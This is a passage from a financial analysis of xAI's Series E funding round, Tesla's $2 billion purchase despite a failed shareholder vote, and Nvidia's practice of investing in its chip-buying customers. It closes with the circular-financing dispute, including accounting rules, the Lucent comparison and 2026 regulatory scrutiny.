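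The funds' reported valuations are of limited use for the Series E. Managers usually start from the price of the latest round, so a fund that had just paid $75.46 a share would normally report a value close to that. Managers also had very little time to change their opinions, because only two month-ends, December and January, fell between the first large purchases and the merger with SpaceX. After that, the funds had SpaceX shares to value.

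Fidelity's *Portfolio Holdings Listing* (2026) for Contrafund, one of the best-known American mutual funds, ranks SpaceX third among the fund's ten largest investments on 9 July 2026. That position may combine SpaceX shares that the fund bought directly with shares it received in exchange for xAI stock. The listing therefore confirms that Fidelity's clients had a large investment in Musk's merged company, but it does not show the size of the Series E purchase.

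Baron is much smaller. It managed about $47.0 billion on 31 March 2026, according to Baron Capital's *Strategy Letter Baron Global Opportunity Strategy Q1 2026* (2026), but it had committed an unusually large share of its clients' money to Musk's companies. Before SpaceX listed, Morningstar expected in *Baron's Big Bet on SpaceX* that the Baron Partners Fund would have over 60% of its net assets in SpaceX and Tesla. Morningstar praised the fund's past returns but warned that its investors bore risks unlike those of any other fund in history.

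In *Co-President's Letter*, Michael Baron (2026), the firm's co-president, called the firm "a stable long-term owner" of SpaceX and found it awkward to accept congratulations on the listing, since the investment was neither beginning nor ending. For a firm with this history, buying xAI shares extended a long bet on Musk, and the same is true of Valor. Both firms' participation is good evidence of confidence in Musk, but weaker evidence that investors without such ties would have paid $250 billion for xAI.

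### Tesla's vote on xAI

Tesla became a Series E investor ten days after the announcement, although its shareholders had been lukewarm about the idea. At the annual meeting in November 2025, they voted on a shareholder proposal asking the board to authorise an investment in xAI, with the amount and form left to the board. In the text reproduced in PRI's *Board Authorization of an Investment in xA at Tesla MotorsI*, the proposer argued that the two companies had "synergies" and pointed to Tesla's use of Grok in its cars.

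Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Shareholders Didn’t Approve of Investment in Musk’s xAI* (2025) reported 1.06 billion votes in favour of the proposal and 916.3 million against, with more than 473 million abstentions. Excluding abstentions, 53.6% voted in favour. However, Tesla's bylaws count abstentions as votes against, which reduced support to about 43%, so the proposal failed. No other proposal at the meeting had half as many abstentions.

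Molla's *Tesla shareholders support Musk much more than Musk's xAI* compares the 38% who voted for the xAI proposal with the nearly 70% who voted for Musk's $1 trillion pay package. The xAI vote was only advisory, so the board could still invest, and Tesla promised to "examine next steps".

### Tesla's purchase and its reasons

On 16 January 2026, Tesla agreed to buy about $2 billion of Series E shares. It told its shareholders on 28 January, in its quarterly results. Mathews (2026), in *Tesla reveals $2 billion investment in Elon Musk’s xAI*, called the purchase one of several surprises for them that day.

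Tesla explained, in a statement quoted in Electrek's *Tesla invests $2 billion in Elon Musk’s xAI cash furnace*, that it builds products that bring AI into the physical world, while xAI develops digital ones such as Grok. The two companies also signed a framework agreement for evaluating possible joint projects. Tesla said the investment and the agreement would together improve its ability to develop and deploy AI products "at scale", but it did not announce any specific joint project. Tesla cars already used Grok before the company owned any xAI shares.

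Like Nvidia and Cisco, Tesla was a supplier that invested in its customer, though it did not give its sales to xAI as a reason. xAI bought $191 million of Tesla's large Megapack batteries in 2024, $506 million in 2025, and $303 million in the first four months of 2026. The 2025 sales equalled a quarter of the amount Tesla invested.

The scandal over Grok's image editing was already public when Tesla signed. Users were flooding X with altered pictures that undressed real people, including children. xAI's backers bought $5.9 billion of Series E shares between the start of January and the merger. Unlike Tesla, many had probably committed in December, before the scandal grew, so their payments are weak evidence of what they thought of it.

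### Objections to the purchase

Tesla shareholders had sued Musk in June 2024 for founding xAI. They argue that he moved Tesla's AI staff, resources and opportunities into a private company, and they want the court to make him hand over his xAI shares to Tesla. Electrek, an electric-vehicle news site, argued that a truly independent Tesla board would have waited for the case to end before investing. It also noted that Musk had said Tesla did not need xAI to build AI products.

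The lawsuit is a weaker objection than it seems. Tesla paid its $2 billion to xAI for new shares, not to Musk, and the plaintiffs can still claim Musk's own shares. The purchase may help their case, because Tesla has stated that xAI's work matters to Tesla's strategy. xAI also didn't need rescuing, since it had already raised more than its target from other investors.

Tesla also said, correctly, that it had paid the same price as other investors. It eventually received 18,990,195 SpaceX shares for its $2 billion. These correspond to 26.5 million Series E shares at exactly $75.46 each when converted back in the same way as Valor's holdings.

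The conflict of interest is harder to dismiss, because Musk ran Tesla and owned about a fifth of it while also controlling xAI. An equal price protects Tesla's shareholders from paying more than Fidelity did, but Fidelity could decide freely whether to invest. Tesla's board was deciding whether to back its chief executive's other company, two months after Tesla's shareholders had failed to approve the idea.

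Tesla never received the preferred stock it had agreed to buy. The purchase had to wait for regulators, and by the time Tesla paid, on 12 March, the merger had turned its right to Series E shares into a right to ordinary SpaceX shares.

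## Why Nvidia buys shares in its own customers

Nvidia was already supplying xAI on a large scale when it first appeared among xAI's shareholders. The shares gave it no control over what xAI bought, because Musk held a majority of the votes, so Nvidia must have expected some other benefit from them. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, defended investments of this kind in November 2025. Fortune (2025) quoted him as saying, "We run OpenAI, we run Anthropic, we run xAI," and reported that he wanted Nvidia's chips to power all the top AI models.

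Nvidia's filings are vaguer about its motives. In its quarterly report for the three months to 26 July 2026, Nvidia (2026) wrote that it invests to "enhance our growth opportunities, cultivate our ecosystem, and strengthen our competitive position". The report does not name xAI.

By then Nvidia held $99 billion of stakes in other companies, fourteen times as much as a year earlier. *Nvidia equity investments hit $99bn in two years* (Dina, 2026) reports that about half was in private companies, many of which buy Nvidia's chips. In the nine months to 25 October 2026, Nvidia spent $58.1 billion on other companies' shares, almost as much as the $61.2 billion it spent buying back its own, according to *Nvidia poured $58.1 billion into AI companies' stock in 9 months* (Osmonbekov, 2026).

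### More chip sales

Nvidia's simplest motive is to fund customers that could not otherwise buy its chips. In the July report, Nvidia warned that customers may postpone purchases because they lack capital. It added that AI model makers and AI clouds (smaller companies that buy GPUs and rent out the computing power) have strong demand but cannot borrow on the terms available to companies with high credit ratings. Nvidia expects its large cloud customers to keep arranging their own sites and power.

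Vendor financing is when a supplier lends to or invests in a customer, which helps the customer buy the supplier's products. The mildest form is giving the customer more time to pay. Nvidia gives some customers with high credit ratings between 90 days and a year, but xAI, which was borrowing at 12.5% in June 2025, was unlikely to qualify. Buying shares in xAI, or a stake in the vehicle that leases it chips, was a way to support a customer with weaker credit.

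### When the investment pays for itself

How much Nvidia can afford to lose on the shares depends on how many extra chips it sells. Suppose that:

- Nvidia invests an amount I.
- Each dollar invested causes a dollars of chip sales that would not otherwise have happened.
- Nvidia's gross margin, the part of the sale price left after the cost of making the product, is m.
- The shares end up worth V.

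Nvidia's gain, compared with keeping the cash, is then

gain = a·m·I + V − I

The first term is the profit on the extra chips, and V − I is the profit or loss on the shares. Nvidia breaks even when V/I = 1 − a·m. With a margin of 75% and one dollar of extra sales for each dollar invested, Nvidia breaks even if the shares are worth a quarter of what it paid for them. If the investment causes no extra sales, the shares must be worth the full purchase price for Nvidia to break even.

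Nvidia reported a gross margin of 74.8% for the quarter to 25 October 2026, which gives these results:

| Extra chip sales per dollar invested (a) | Part of their cost that the shares must keep |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 0.25 | 81% |
| 0.50 | 63% |
| 1.00 | 25% |
| 1.34 or more | nothing |

On a $1 billion investment with a = 1, for example, Nvidia would earn $748 million on the extra chips, so it could lose the same amount on the shares without being worse off. An ordinary fund manager who bought the same shares at the same price would have no chip profits to offset the loss, so Nvidia could reasonably accept a price for xAI that a purely financial investor would refuse.

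The result changes little with the margin. Nvidia expects a margin of 71% to 72% in Q4 FY27, according to secwatch.observer's summary of the company's results, *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). At that margin and a = 1, the shares would have to keep 28% or 29% of their cost. In the autumn of 2025, when Nvidia was deciding about xAI, the margin was 73.4%, and the shares would have had to keep 27%.

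Tax matters more. Nvidia's tax rate in the first half of its 2027 financial year was 16.5%, which leaves about 62 cents of after-tax profit on each dollar of extra sales. For Nvidia to break even, the shares would then have to retain about 38% of their purchase price, ignoring any tax relief on the loss. The formula also leaves out timing. Nvidia earns the profit on the chips when it delivers them, but may wait years to learn what the shares are worth.

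### How borrowing raises the sales

An investor's dollar can support more than a dollar of purchases if lenders add to it, as in the vehicle that leases chips to xAI. The October 2025 plan called for $7.5 billion of equity and $12.5 billion of debt, so each dollar of equity would support $2.67 of chip purchases. At that ratio, Nvidia's planned $2 billion would support $5.3 billion.

If all those purchases were extra sales, a would be 2.67, and Nvidia would earn about $4.0 billion on the chips at its current margin. Even if it lost its entire $2 billion investment in the vehicle, it would still have a net gain of $2 billion. With a worthless stake, Nvidia would break even if only half of the purchases were extra. The deal that Apollo described used a slightly higher proportion of debt than the October plan, so each dollar of equity supported more chips, at $2.84 ($5.4 billion of chips for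 $1.9 billion of equity).

Counting in proportion is only one way to divide the credit. Nvidia was an anchor investor, so some of the others may have joined because Nvidia did. If the whole $20 billion depended on Nvidia's $2 billion, a would be 10 and the profit on the chips would be about $15 billion. If Valor could have found another investor to replace Nvidia, a would be zero. The deal's published terms are compatible with any value of a between zero and 10.

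Buying Series E shares probably increased Nvidia's sales less than investing in the vehicle did. The vehicle exists to buy GPUs, whereas xAI could spend the money from its shares on buildings, power equipment, salaries or interest. The round also raised well over its target, so xAI could probably have replaced most of Nvidia's money, unless Nvidia's name helped attract the other investors.

### When chips are scarce

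Money that xAI spent on Nvidia's GPUs did not necessarily increase Nvidia's sales. Suppose Nvidia can make 100,000 chips in a quarter and already has orders for 120,000. If it invests in a customer that then orders another 10,000, orders rise to 130,000, but Nvidia still sells 100,000. The investment adds no sales that quarter, though the customer may get chips that another buyer would have had.

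This was close to Nvidia's actual position. Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, told investors in Nvidia's *NVDA Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025) that revenue had risen 62% in a year to $57 billion a quarter. Alpha Spread, a financial data site, reported in its summary of the call that demand exceeded supply. In the July 2026 report, Nvidia still described "certain supply constraints". A company that can sell everything it makes has little to gain in the current quarter from paying for more orders.

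The argument is weaker over a longer period, because Nvidia has to order supplies years ahead. By July 2026 it had committed $279 billion to suppliers, mainly for memory and manufacturing, including $88 billion for the financial year ending in January 2029. By October the total was $390 billion, according to secwatch.observer. Nvidia will need customers who can pay for what those suppliers produce, and an investment that adds nothing to sales now may help keep a buyer in business until then.

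Nvidia's investment probably had the largest effect on xAI's GPU purchases in the second half of 2025, when borrowing and leasing were both expensive for the company. If investors had put in less money, xAI would probably have bought fewer GPUs or bought them later. Other funding became easier to find once SpaceX owned xAI and could guarantee its debts. Nobody outside the companies can measure the effect, because that would require knowing what xAI would have ordered without Nvidia's investment.

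### A discount that leaves the list price alone

Buying a customer's shares can also work as a price cut. Suppose a customer buys $5 billion of chips from Nvidia, and Nvidia pays $1 billion for shares in the customer that an independent investor would value at $750 million. Nvidia has in effect given the customer $250 million, a 5% discount on the chips.

A supplier has several reasons to prefer this to an open discount. Other customers cannot point to a lower price and ask for the same. The supplier also keeps the shares, so it may recover the $250 million if the customer does well, which it could not do with an ordinary discount. Finally, Nvidia records gains and losses on shares under "other income", which does not count toward gross margin, so overpaying for a stake would not lower the reported margin on its chips.

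All this depends on the supplier overpaying for the shares. If the price is fair, the customer receives capital but no discount, although capital can be valuable to a company that has trouble raising it. There is little sign that Nvidia overpaid for the Series E. Tesla said it paid the same price as other investors, and Fidelity and Baron, which do not sell chips, also bought shares in the round. Nvidia's terms in the chip vehicle are not public, so a concession there is harder to rule out.

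Nvidia's agreements with AI clouds are a clearer example of a concession. These companies buy Nvidia's equipment, and Nvidia promises to rent computing capacity from them, typically for six years. The clouds can withdraw the capacity whenever another customer offers more, which leaves Nvidia with whatever they cannot sell elsewhere. In return, Nvidia may receive a share of the revenue from those other customers. An insurer would charge for protection against unsold capacity, so the clouds receive something of value from Nvidia on top of the chips.

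### The return on the shares

Nvidia also expects to make money on the shares themselves. When it announced results in August 2026, Kress said the benefits of investing in partners included both "the business they create for us" and the return on the shares, and that "our risk is limited" (Fortune, 2026).

The results up to then supported her. Nvidia made $23.7 billion on shares in the first half of its 2027 financial year, compared with $133.3 billion of gross profit on its products. Its best-known success is Intel, the American chipmaker, whose shares it bought for $5 billion. A filing in August 2026 valued them at nearly $25 billion, according to TechSpot. The price of xAI shares had also risen by the Series E, to about three and a half times what Nvidia had paid in the Series C a year earlier.

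Most of these were paper gains. Short-term restrictions still prevented Nvidia from selling about $37 billion of its listed shares. The gains soon shrank, and in the quarter to October 2026 Nvidia made only $1.8 billion on shares, after a $1 billion loss on its private holdings. Dina (2026) reported in *Nvidia OpenAI backstop halved as 13F reveals its stakes* that Nvidia's stakes in Intel and SpaceX had swung by $20 billion, based on an earlier 13F, the quarterly filing in which large US investors disclose their listed shares.

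Kress's view that the risk is limited also assumes that Nvidia's stakes and chip sales will not fall together. James Kisner, an analyst at Water Tower Research, told Osmonbekov that Nvidia was "double exposed" because, if spending on AI faltered, it would sell fewer chips while its customers' shares lost value. Nvidia would keep the profit on chips already sold, so the break-even calculation would still hold for the original deal, but it would take the loss on the shares while its main business was shrinking. A fund manager that wanted only a return could avoid this by also investing in other industries.

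Kress's partial answer is that Nvidia's equipment is "fungible and durable" and can serve other business. This is true for the industry as a whole if only one company fails, but it helps less in a general downturn, when few other companies would be looking for GPUs.

### Keeping customers away from rival chips

xAI had alternatives to Nvidia, such as AMD's GPUs and the AI chips that Google designs, called tensor processing units (TPUs). A large AI company can also design chips of its own. Once it has moved its software and its engineers to another type of chip, Nvidia may lose years of orders.

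Much of Nvidia's protection comes from CUDA, the software programmers use to run their work on its GPUs. Programs written for CUDA don't run directly on other companies' chips, and moving them takes time and money. According to Alpha Spread's summary of the November 2025 call, Nvidia intends its investments in companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic to deepen technical relationships, extend CUDA's reach and earn strong returns. Huang's remark about running all three AI companies fits the aim of extending CUDA's reach.

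Nvidia's dealings with OpenAI provide direct evidence of this motive. In August 2026 Nvidia agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion of lease and power payments for OpenAI at a data centre campus in Ohio. In exchange, "the site will exclusively host NVIDIA AI infrastructure", with limited exceptions, under 20-year leases. Nvidia is using its financial strength to keep competitors' chips out of the campus.

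Nothing comparable is public for xAI. When Nvidia first invested, AMD invested alongside it, so the shares can hardly have come with a promise to buy from only one of them. Each may have invested partly because the other was. A stake in the chip vehicle was better suited to securing chip sales than preferred stock was. The vehicle reportedly planned to buy Nvidia processors, while xAI could spend the money from its shares with any supplier. The five-year leases also commit xAI to paying for those processors even if it later prefers a competitor's.

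Nvidia disclosed that competition regulators in the US, UK, EU, China and South Korea had asked about its stakes in AI model developers, its deals with them, and how it allocates scarce supply. These requests for information do not mean that Nvidia broke any rules. But a supplier that decides who gets its chips first could favour customers it partly owns, and xAI would have been one of them.

### More buyers than the big cloud companies

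Nvidia has another reason to want companies like xAI to survive. Its largest customers include the hyperscalers, the few companies that run the world's biggest cloud services, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google. They buy enough chips to bargain hard over prices, and they also design their own AI chips. If AI companies had to rent all their computing power from hyperscalers, those few buyers would decide how much of it ran on Nvidia chips.

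xAI suits this motive especially well because it built its own data centres and filled them with Nvidia's GPUs. An AI company that rents from Google's cloud may end up on TPUs without Nvidia having any say, whereas xAI chose its own chips.

Nvidia's sales outside the hyperscale group have grown quickly:

| Data centre revenue, $ billion | Quarter to July 2025 | Quarter to July 2026 | Quarter to October 2026 |
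|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperscale | 24.2 | 48.7 | 60.1 |
| AI clouds, industrial and enterprise | 16.9 | 40.3 | 47.5 |
| Second group's share of the total | 41% | 45% | 44% |

Kress has described the business beyond the hyperscalers as about half of the total, according to Fortune (2026), which slightly overstates its share. This business is also not fully independent of the hyperscalers. Nvidia attributes part of its growth to hyperscalers that rent from AI clouds, so some of the demand still comes from the companies on which Nvidia would like to depend less.

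AI companies have become a large source of business for Nvidia. In Nvidia's August 2026 results announcement, Huang said that one AI lab had driven the earlier build-out and that many now did. Kress expected labs to contribute about a quarter of Nvidia's business in the following year. Supporting several labs protects Nvidia against the failure of any one, and xAI was among the few with enough backing to build at the largest scale. But this strategy replaces Nvidia's dependence on the hyperscalers with dependence on companies it may have to keep financing.

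### Knowing early what customers will need

Nvidia orders memory and factory capacity years in advance, so it has to guess what its customers will want. It wrote in the July report that it secures critical supplies "when we have visibility into customer demand". A close relationship with xAI could give Nvidia some of that visibility by helping it learn when the next data centre will be ready, how much power it will have, and which kinds of chips and networks work best at that size.

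Nvidia would have learned much of this without owning shares. xAI built Colossus to an Nvidia reference design, and a customer planning to order tens of thousands of GPUs has to discuss the details with the manufacturer. Owning shares might also give Nvidia financial information, because an investor deciding whether to put more money into a private company can ask how much cash it has and how long that will last. The answers would help Nvidia judge whether the orders were likely to be real. Nvidia has not said what information it received as a shareholder, so this benefit is plausible but has little evidence behind it.

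### xAI among Nvidia's other stakes

The July 2026 report gives totals for Nvidia's investments but no amounts for individual companies. The table therefore combines those totals with amounts that the press reported for particular deals:

| Investment | Agreed, planned or reported | Paid or held | Related business |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI preferred stock | no figure | no figure | GPUs and networking for Colossus |
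| Vehicle that leases chips to xAI | up to $2 billion | no separate figure | Vehicle buys Nvidia GPUs |
| OpenAI | up to $100 billion in the 2025 plan | no separate figure | Separate guarantee of up to $105 billion for the Ohio site |
| Anthropic | up to $10 billion | no separate figure | Nvidia supplies GPUs that run its models |
| Intel | $5 billion | $5 billion paid | Joint work on processors for PCs and data centres |
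| AI cloud companies | no total for shares | no total for shares | $36 billion of promised capacity purchases, $3.5 billion of lease guarantees |
| All equity investments | $25 billion still to pay | $99 billion held | – |

Most of the $99 billion is the value of Nvidia's stakes where a market price or a recent deal was available, and what Nvidia had paid for them where neither was. The figure is therefore not the total that Nvidia spent. The $25 billion is for future investments in AI model makers, companies that finance infrastructure, and other private companies. Some of it depends on conditions that may not be met. The guarantees and capacity purchases are not investments in shares, and Nvidia may never have to pay most of that money.

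Nvidia's stake in Intel was part of a product partnership, whereas its other investments were mainly meant to help customers buy GPUs. The companies planned to combine Intel's processors with Nvidia's graphics in PC chips, and to develop custom Intel processors for Nvidia's data centre systems. The stake's large gain is therefore poor evidence that investing in chip buyers is profitable.

Nvidia's dealings with OpenAI show that it may commit far less than it announces. By August 2026, according to Fortune, Nvidia had publicised nearly $50 billion of investments in all the leading AI labs combined, less than half of what the 2025 plan had foreseen for OpenAI alone. Dina reported that Nvidia had also cut its promised support for OpenAI's data centres from $250 billion to less than $120 billion. The "up to $2 billion" reported for the xAI vehicle may likewise exceed what Nvidia actually commits.

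The July report may include that investment in the $3.3 billion of stakes Nvidia held in "infrastructure financiers". Nvidia accounted for these stakes by the equity method, which records an investor's share of another company's profits and losses. US companies often use this method for sizeable stakes in investment partnerships, and Valor's fund is a partnership that finances AI infrastructure. If so, the investment was worth at most $3.3 billion in July, which is consistent with the reported ceiling.

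The $2 billion commitment to the vehicle was small for Nvidia, which was earning about that much revenue every three days in late 2025.

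## The dispute over circular financing

Circular financing is the critics' name for deals in which a supplier's investment returns to it as sales revenue. In the simplest case, Nvidia pays $1 billion for new shares in an AI company, and the company spends it on Nvidia's chips. Nvidia then reports $1 billion of sales, although no money has come from anyone else. Critics say such sales overstate what the people and businesses using AI will eventually pay for, and that share prices based on them are too high.

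Share prices can magnify the effect. Nvidia's market value was $4.5 trillion in November 2025, according to Reuters' *Nvidia Issues Memo Rebutting Skeptical Analyst* (2025), or about $20 for each dollar of annual sales at its pace then. Investors who mistook $1 billion of sales that Nvidia had funded itself for lasting demand might have overvalued the company by $20 billion.

### Three accusations under one name

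People who call Nvidia's deals circular may mean any of three things:

- False accounting: the supplier reports sales that did not happen, or hides what it paid the customer to get them.
- Self-funded sales: the sales are real and the accounts are correct, but the customer could not have bought so much without the supplier's money.
- Spreading losses: suppliers, customers and lenders have so much money in one another that the failure of one would damage the rest.

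An investigator can use contracts and bank records to settle an accusation of false accounting. Whether a supplier is funding its own sales is a matter of degree, because nobody knows exactly what the customer would have bought without the supplier's money. Losses can spread even if every sale was sound when the supplier made it.

### When a sale counts in full

Under US accounting rules, a supplier records a sale when the customer takes control of the goods. Deloitte's *Determine the Transaction Price* explains that the supplier must also think it probable that it will collect substantially all of what the customer owes. If the customer has a long time to pay, the supplier treats part of the price as interest, not sales revenue.

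US accounting standards require a supplier that pays its customer to deduct the payment from revenue unless it receives a distinct good or service in return (FASB, 2025). RevenueHub's *Consideration Payable to a Customer* suggests testing whether the good or service is distinct by asking if the supplier could have obtained the same benefit from someone who was not a customer. A manufacturer that pays a shop for shelf space fails this test because the space is worthless to the manufacturer unless the shop sells its goods. If the supplier receives something distinct but pays more than its fair value, it deducts the excess. If it cannot estimate the fair value, it deducts the whole payment.

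Deloitte's *Consideration Payable to a Customer* makes clear that the rule also covers payments in the supplier's own shares. If a chipmaker gives a customer the right to buy its shares cheaply once the customer has ordered a certain number of chips, the value of that right reduces the chipmaker's revenue, just as a cash rebate would.

Buying the customer's shares is different because the supplier receives an asset that it can keep or sell. At a fair price it has given nothing away, so it has nothing to deduct. Suppose that Nvidia sells a customer $5 billion of chips and pays the customer $1 billion:

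| What Nvidia receives for its $1 billion | Revenue it should report |
|---|---|
| Nothing (a rebate) | $4.0 billion |
| Shares worth $1 billion | $5.0 billion |
| Shares worth $750 million | $4.75 billion |

The last row is the discount given through an inflated share price. In principle, this discount should lower Nvidia's reported revenue and margin. It doesn't only if Nvidia and its auditor accept $1 billion as the fair value of the shares, which is a matter of judgement for a private company without a market price. The best evidence is usually what independent investors paid for the same shares at the same time.

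Sometimes a supplier receives a customer's shares as part of the payment for its goods. In *Accounting for Share-Based Payment From Customers*, the accounting firm Crowe advises companies to check whether shares from a customer are payment or part of a separate investment. Nvidia's deals seem to include both kinds, based on *NVIDIA, A Little Bit of Money In*, an analysis by Cape Fear Advisors (2026) of what three GPU buyers disclosed. Nvidia invested $2.0 billion in the AI cloud company CoreWeave and also invested cash in Nebius, a CoreWeave competitor. IREN, another GPU buyer, added the value of the shares in its deal to the cost of its machines, which suggests that the shares were part of the price.

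These rules are less strict for share purchases than for loans. A supplier that lends a weak customer the purchase price must assess whether the customer will repay it. If the supplier buys shares instead, the customer has cash to pay for the chips on delivery, so the sale passes that test easily. The supplier's risk of loss moves from the unpaid bill to the shares. The accounts can therefore be correct even when the supplier's own money pays for some of its sales, a point that critics who accuse Nvidia of fraud often overlook.

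### Telecom suppliers around 2000

In the late 1990s, new telephone and internet companies borrowed heavily to build networks, and equipment manufacturers competed to lend them the money. Lucent, an American manufacturer that had split off from AT&T in 1996, lent the most.

The finance magazine CFO and eWeek's *Vendor Financing Backfires* reported these amounts:

| Supplier | Financing for customers | Date |
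|---|---|---|
| Lucent | $7.2 billion committed | March 2000 |
| Nortel | $4.1 billion committed | End of 2000 |
| Motorola | $1.2 billion committed | March 2000 |
| Cisco | about $340 million lent | May 2000 |
| Cisco | $1.1 billion offered, of $2 billion available | Spring 2001 |

Cisco had done almost no such lending before 2000, and most of its 2001 financing consisted of leases. Lucent went much further. According to Treasury & Risk (2002), Lucent's treasurer, Martina Hund-Mejean, found that sales staff had pushed the finance department aside. They ignored warnings about customers' ability to pay and offered enough credit to close the deal, which kept revenue growing at the rate Wall Street wanted.

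Lucent's customers then began to fail. It had extended $8.1 billion of credit in all, according to Internet News' *Lucent Still Sees Light At End Of Tunnel*, and hundreds of bankruptcies among internet and telephone companies left it with billions in unpaid bills. A case at Nortel, its Canadian competitor, shows how little a lender could recover. Nortel had extended $150 million of credit to NETtel Communications, which filed for bankruptcy in October 2000. The highest bid for NETtel's assets was $21.4 million, so even if Nortel had received all of it, it would have recovered 14 cents per dollar of credit.

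The suppliers also lost future sales, because the bankrupt companies had been their customers. When the start-up Winstar failed in 2001 owing money to Lucent, Bob Ray of the credit-rating agency Moody's told Tech Monitor that vendor financing was a concern for every telecom supplier, but a larger one at Lucent because its loans were larger and its finances weaker. Euromoney's *Vendor finance* counted such suppliers among the most reckless lenders of the boom.

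### What Nvidia has in common with Lucent

The resemblance is strongest in the customers. Like the young telephone companies, xAI was spending far more on equipment than it earned, so if it had failed, its supplier would have lost both an investment and a customer.

Nvidia's support for other companies is also substantial compared with Lucent's. Lucent's $7.2 billion of support equalled about 19% of its sales in its 1999 financial year. The $99 billion of stakes that Nvidia held in July 2026 equalled about 33% of its sales over the preceding four quarters, or about 24% without Intel, whose partnership with Nvidia had other purposes. The comparison is rough because the value of Nvidia's stakes includes large gains, some of the stakes are in companies that buy no chips, and the total excludes Nvidia's guarantees.

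Three differences matter more than the names of the companies:

- Nvidia mostly buys shares, whereas Lucent mostly lent. A customer does not have to repay shares by a certain date, so Nvidia's investment cannot push it into default. But if the customer fails anyway, shareholders are paid last.
- Lucent could not afford its losses. It used up $2.2 billion of cash in the last three months of 2000 alone. Nvidia returned $28.1 billion to its shareholders in the quarter to October 2026, according to secwatch.observer.
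- Nvidia's customers were still asking for more chips than it could supply, whereas the telephone companies had built more capacity than their customers needed.

The scarcity of GPUs is good evidence that AI companies want computing power and that chips are not sitting unused in warehouses. It is poor evidence of final demand, because a GPU can be fully occupied training the next version of Grok while no customer is paying for that work yet. The dispute is about whether AI companies' users will ever pay enough to cover the cost of the computing power.

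### Nvidia's memo and its critics

In November 2025, a little-known Substack writer accused Nvidia of running a "circular financing scheme" and compared the company with Lucent and with Enron, the energy company that hid its losses. The American Bazaar reported that the writer relied on an AI analysis of Nvidia's accounts, which supposedly showed that unsold chips were piling up and that customers could not pay.

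A better-known critic was Michael Burry, the investor who had bet against the US housing market before the 2008 crisis. Rogelberg (2025) reported in *'Big Short' investor Michael Burry warns Nvidia is the Cisco equivalent* that Burry saw Nvidia as the Cisco of the AI boom. Burry also attacked Nvidia's share buybacks and its practice of paying staff in shares, according to Bloomberg's *Burry Defends His Nvidia Criticism as Company Pushes Back* (2025). Those complaints are unrelated to investing in customers, though the press often reported the two together.

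Nvidia answered its critics in a seven-page memo to Wall Street analysts over the weekend of 22 November. Yahoo Finance's *Nvidia Says It Isn't Using 'Circular Financing' Schemes* reported that the company denied that it engaged in vendor financing and that it invested in customers to inflate its revenue. Stocktwits quoted the memo's description of Enron, WorldCom and Lucent as "historical accounting frauds" that "featured vendor financing and SPVs".

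Nvidia had good grounds for denying fraud, but the rest of its denial was too broad. It already owned shares in xAI, a customer that needed outside money to buy chips, and such an investment is vendor financing in the ordinary sense. The mention of SPVs was also unfortunate, because Valor's vehicle for xAI, which Nvidia was helping to fund, closed its first chip purchase that same month. But unlike Enron, which used such vehicles to hide debt, xAI reports all its debt to Valor on its balance sheet.

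The claim that customers could not pay is easier to check a year later. In January 2026, customers owed Nvidia $38.5 billion, or about 51 days of sales. The figure fell to 45 days in April, based on Nvidia's balance sheet for that month, then rose to 60 days in July, when customers owed $63.1 billion. Longer payment terms for some large customers may explain most of the rise. If customers in general had been unable to pay in late 2025, the figure probably would not have fallen before it rose.

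Neither Burry nor Jim Chanos, another investor known for betting against companies, accepted Nvidia's answer. In *NVIDIA Isn't Enron*, an article in the newsletter Where's Your Ed At, Ed Zitron mocked Nvidia for spending thousands of words explaining that it was nothing like Enron. Even if that is true, Nvidia could still depend too much on customers it finances.

Nvidia later became more open about financing its customers, and the dispute shifted from whether it did so to whether it was wise. By September 2026, Huang had explained at a Goldman Sachs event how the financing worked, according to Cape Fear Advisors. A Wall Street Journal profile of Colette Kress then linked the financing to high GPU prices, as reported in TechSpot's *Nvidia deliberately kept GPU prices high through circular financing deals, report claims*.

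### How much of the revenue could be Nvidia's own money?

At most 20% of Nvidia's revenue in the nine months to 25 October 2026 could have been its own cash returning from companies it invested in. Nvidia spent $58.1 billion on other companies' shares in that period and had revenue of $293.6 billion, including $115.8 billion in the quarter it reported on 17 November.

The ratio is similar over a full year. Nvidia had revenue of $68.1 billion in the quarter to January 2026, bringing the year's total to about $362 billion. Its spending on shares in that quarter is harder to establish, but it owned about $35 billion of shares in other companies at the quarter's end. The ratio for the year would be 16% if Nvidia bought none of those shares during the quarter and 26% if it bought all of them.

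At most a fifth of Nvidia's revenue in those nine months could have come from the $58.1 billion, so Nvidia was not financing most of its own sales. The actual share is smaller, because some of the money went to companies that buy no chips, and customers spend part of what they raise on buildings, electricity and staff. If half of the money came back as orders, it paid for 10% of Nvidia's sales.

Critics have a stronger case when they focus on revenue growth, which is what investors in Nvidia are paying for. Nvidia's revenue was $145.8 billion higher than in the same nine months a year earlier, and the $58.1 billion equals 40% of that increase. Even if only half of the $58.1 billion returned as orders, Nvidia's own money could account for a fifth of the increase.

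The ratio also leaves out sales that depend on Nvidia's support but don't use its cash. A guarantee costs Nvidia nothing at first, but it can lead a lender to finance a whole data centre. The ratio likewise omits chips bought with borrowed money by the vehicle that leases them to xAI. The share of sales that would disappear without Nvidia's help could therefore be higher than 20%. It could also be much lower if other investors would have provided the money instead.

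Nvidia could dismiss the charge of circular financing more easily in 2025. In July of that year, its stakes came to about $7 billion, or 15% of one quarter's revenue. A year later, they slightly exceeded its latest quarterly revenue of $96.2 billion. Anyone who quotes the 2025 memo to answer the charge in late 2026 is applying it to a much larger set of investments than it was written about.

### Regulators and researchers in 2026

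The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has begun investigating Nvidia's accounting. Reuters reported the subject of the inquiry on 20 November 2026, citing two people briefed on the matter, according to Slashdot's *Nvidia's Accounting Practices Now Being Investigated by America's SEC* (2026), and Nvidia's shares fell about 13% that day. The inquiry was at an early stage and might end without charges, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Nvidia faces accounting probe amid deepening turmoil*. The Wall Street Journal could not establish exactly what the SEC was examining. The inquiry may not concern Nvidia's investments in customers, so for now it is not evidence of false accounting in those deals.

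Central banks have worried mainly that losses could spread. The US Federal Reserve devoted a section of its November 2026 stability report to debt in the data centre build-out, which Lichtenberg (2026) describes in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*. The Fed found that seven companies, including Nvidia, had more than $3 trillion of future leases, purchase contracts and guarantees that do not appear as debt. It warned against comparing the total directly with debt, and the companies will not lose nearly that much, since most of it is payment for things they expect to use.

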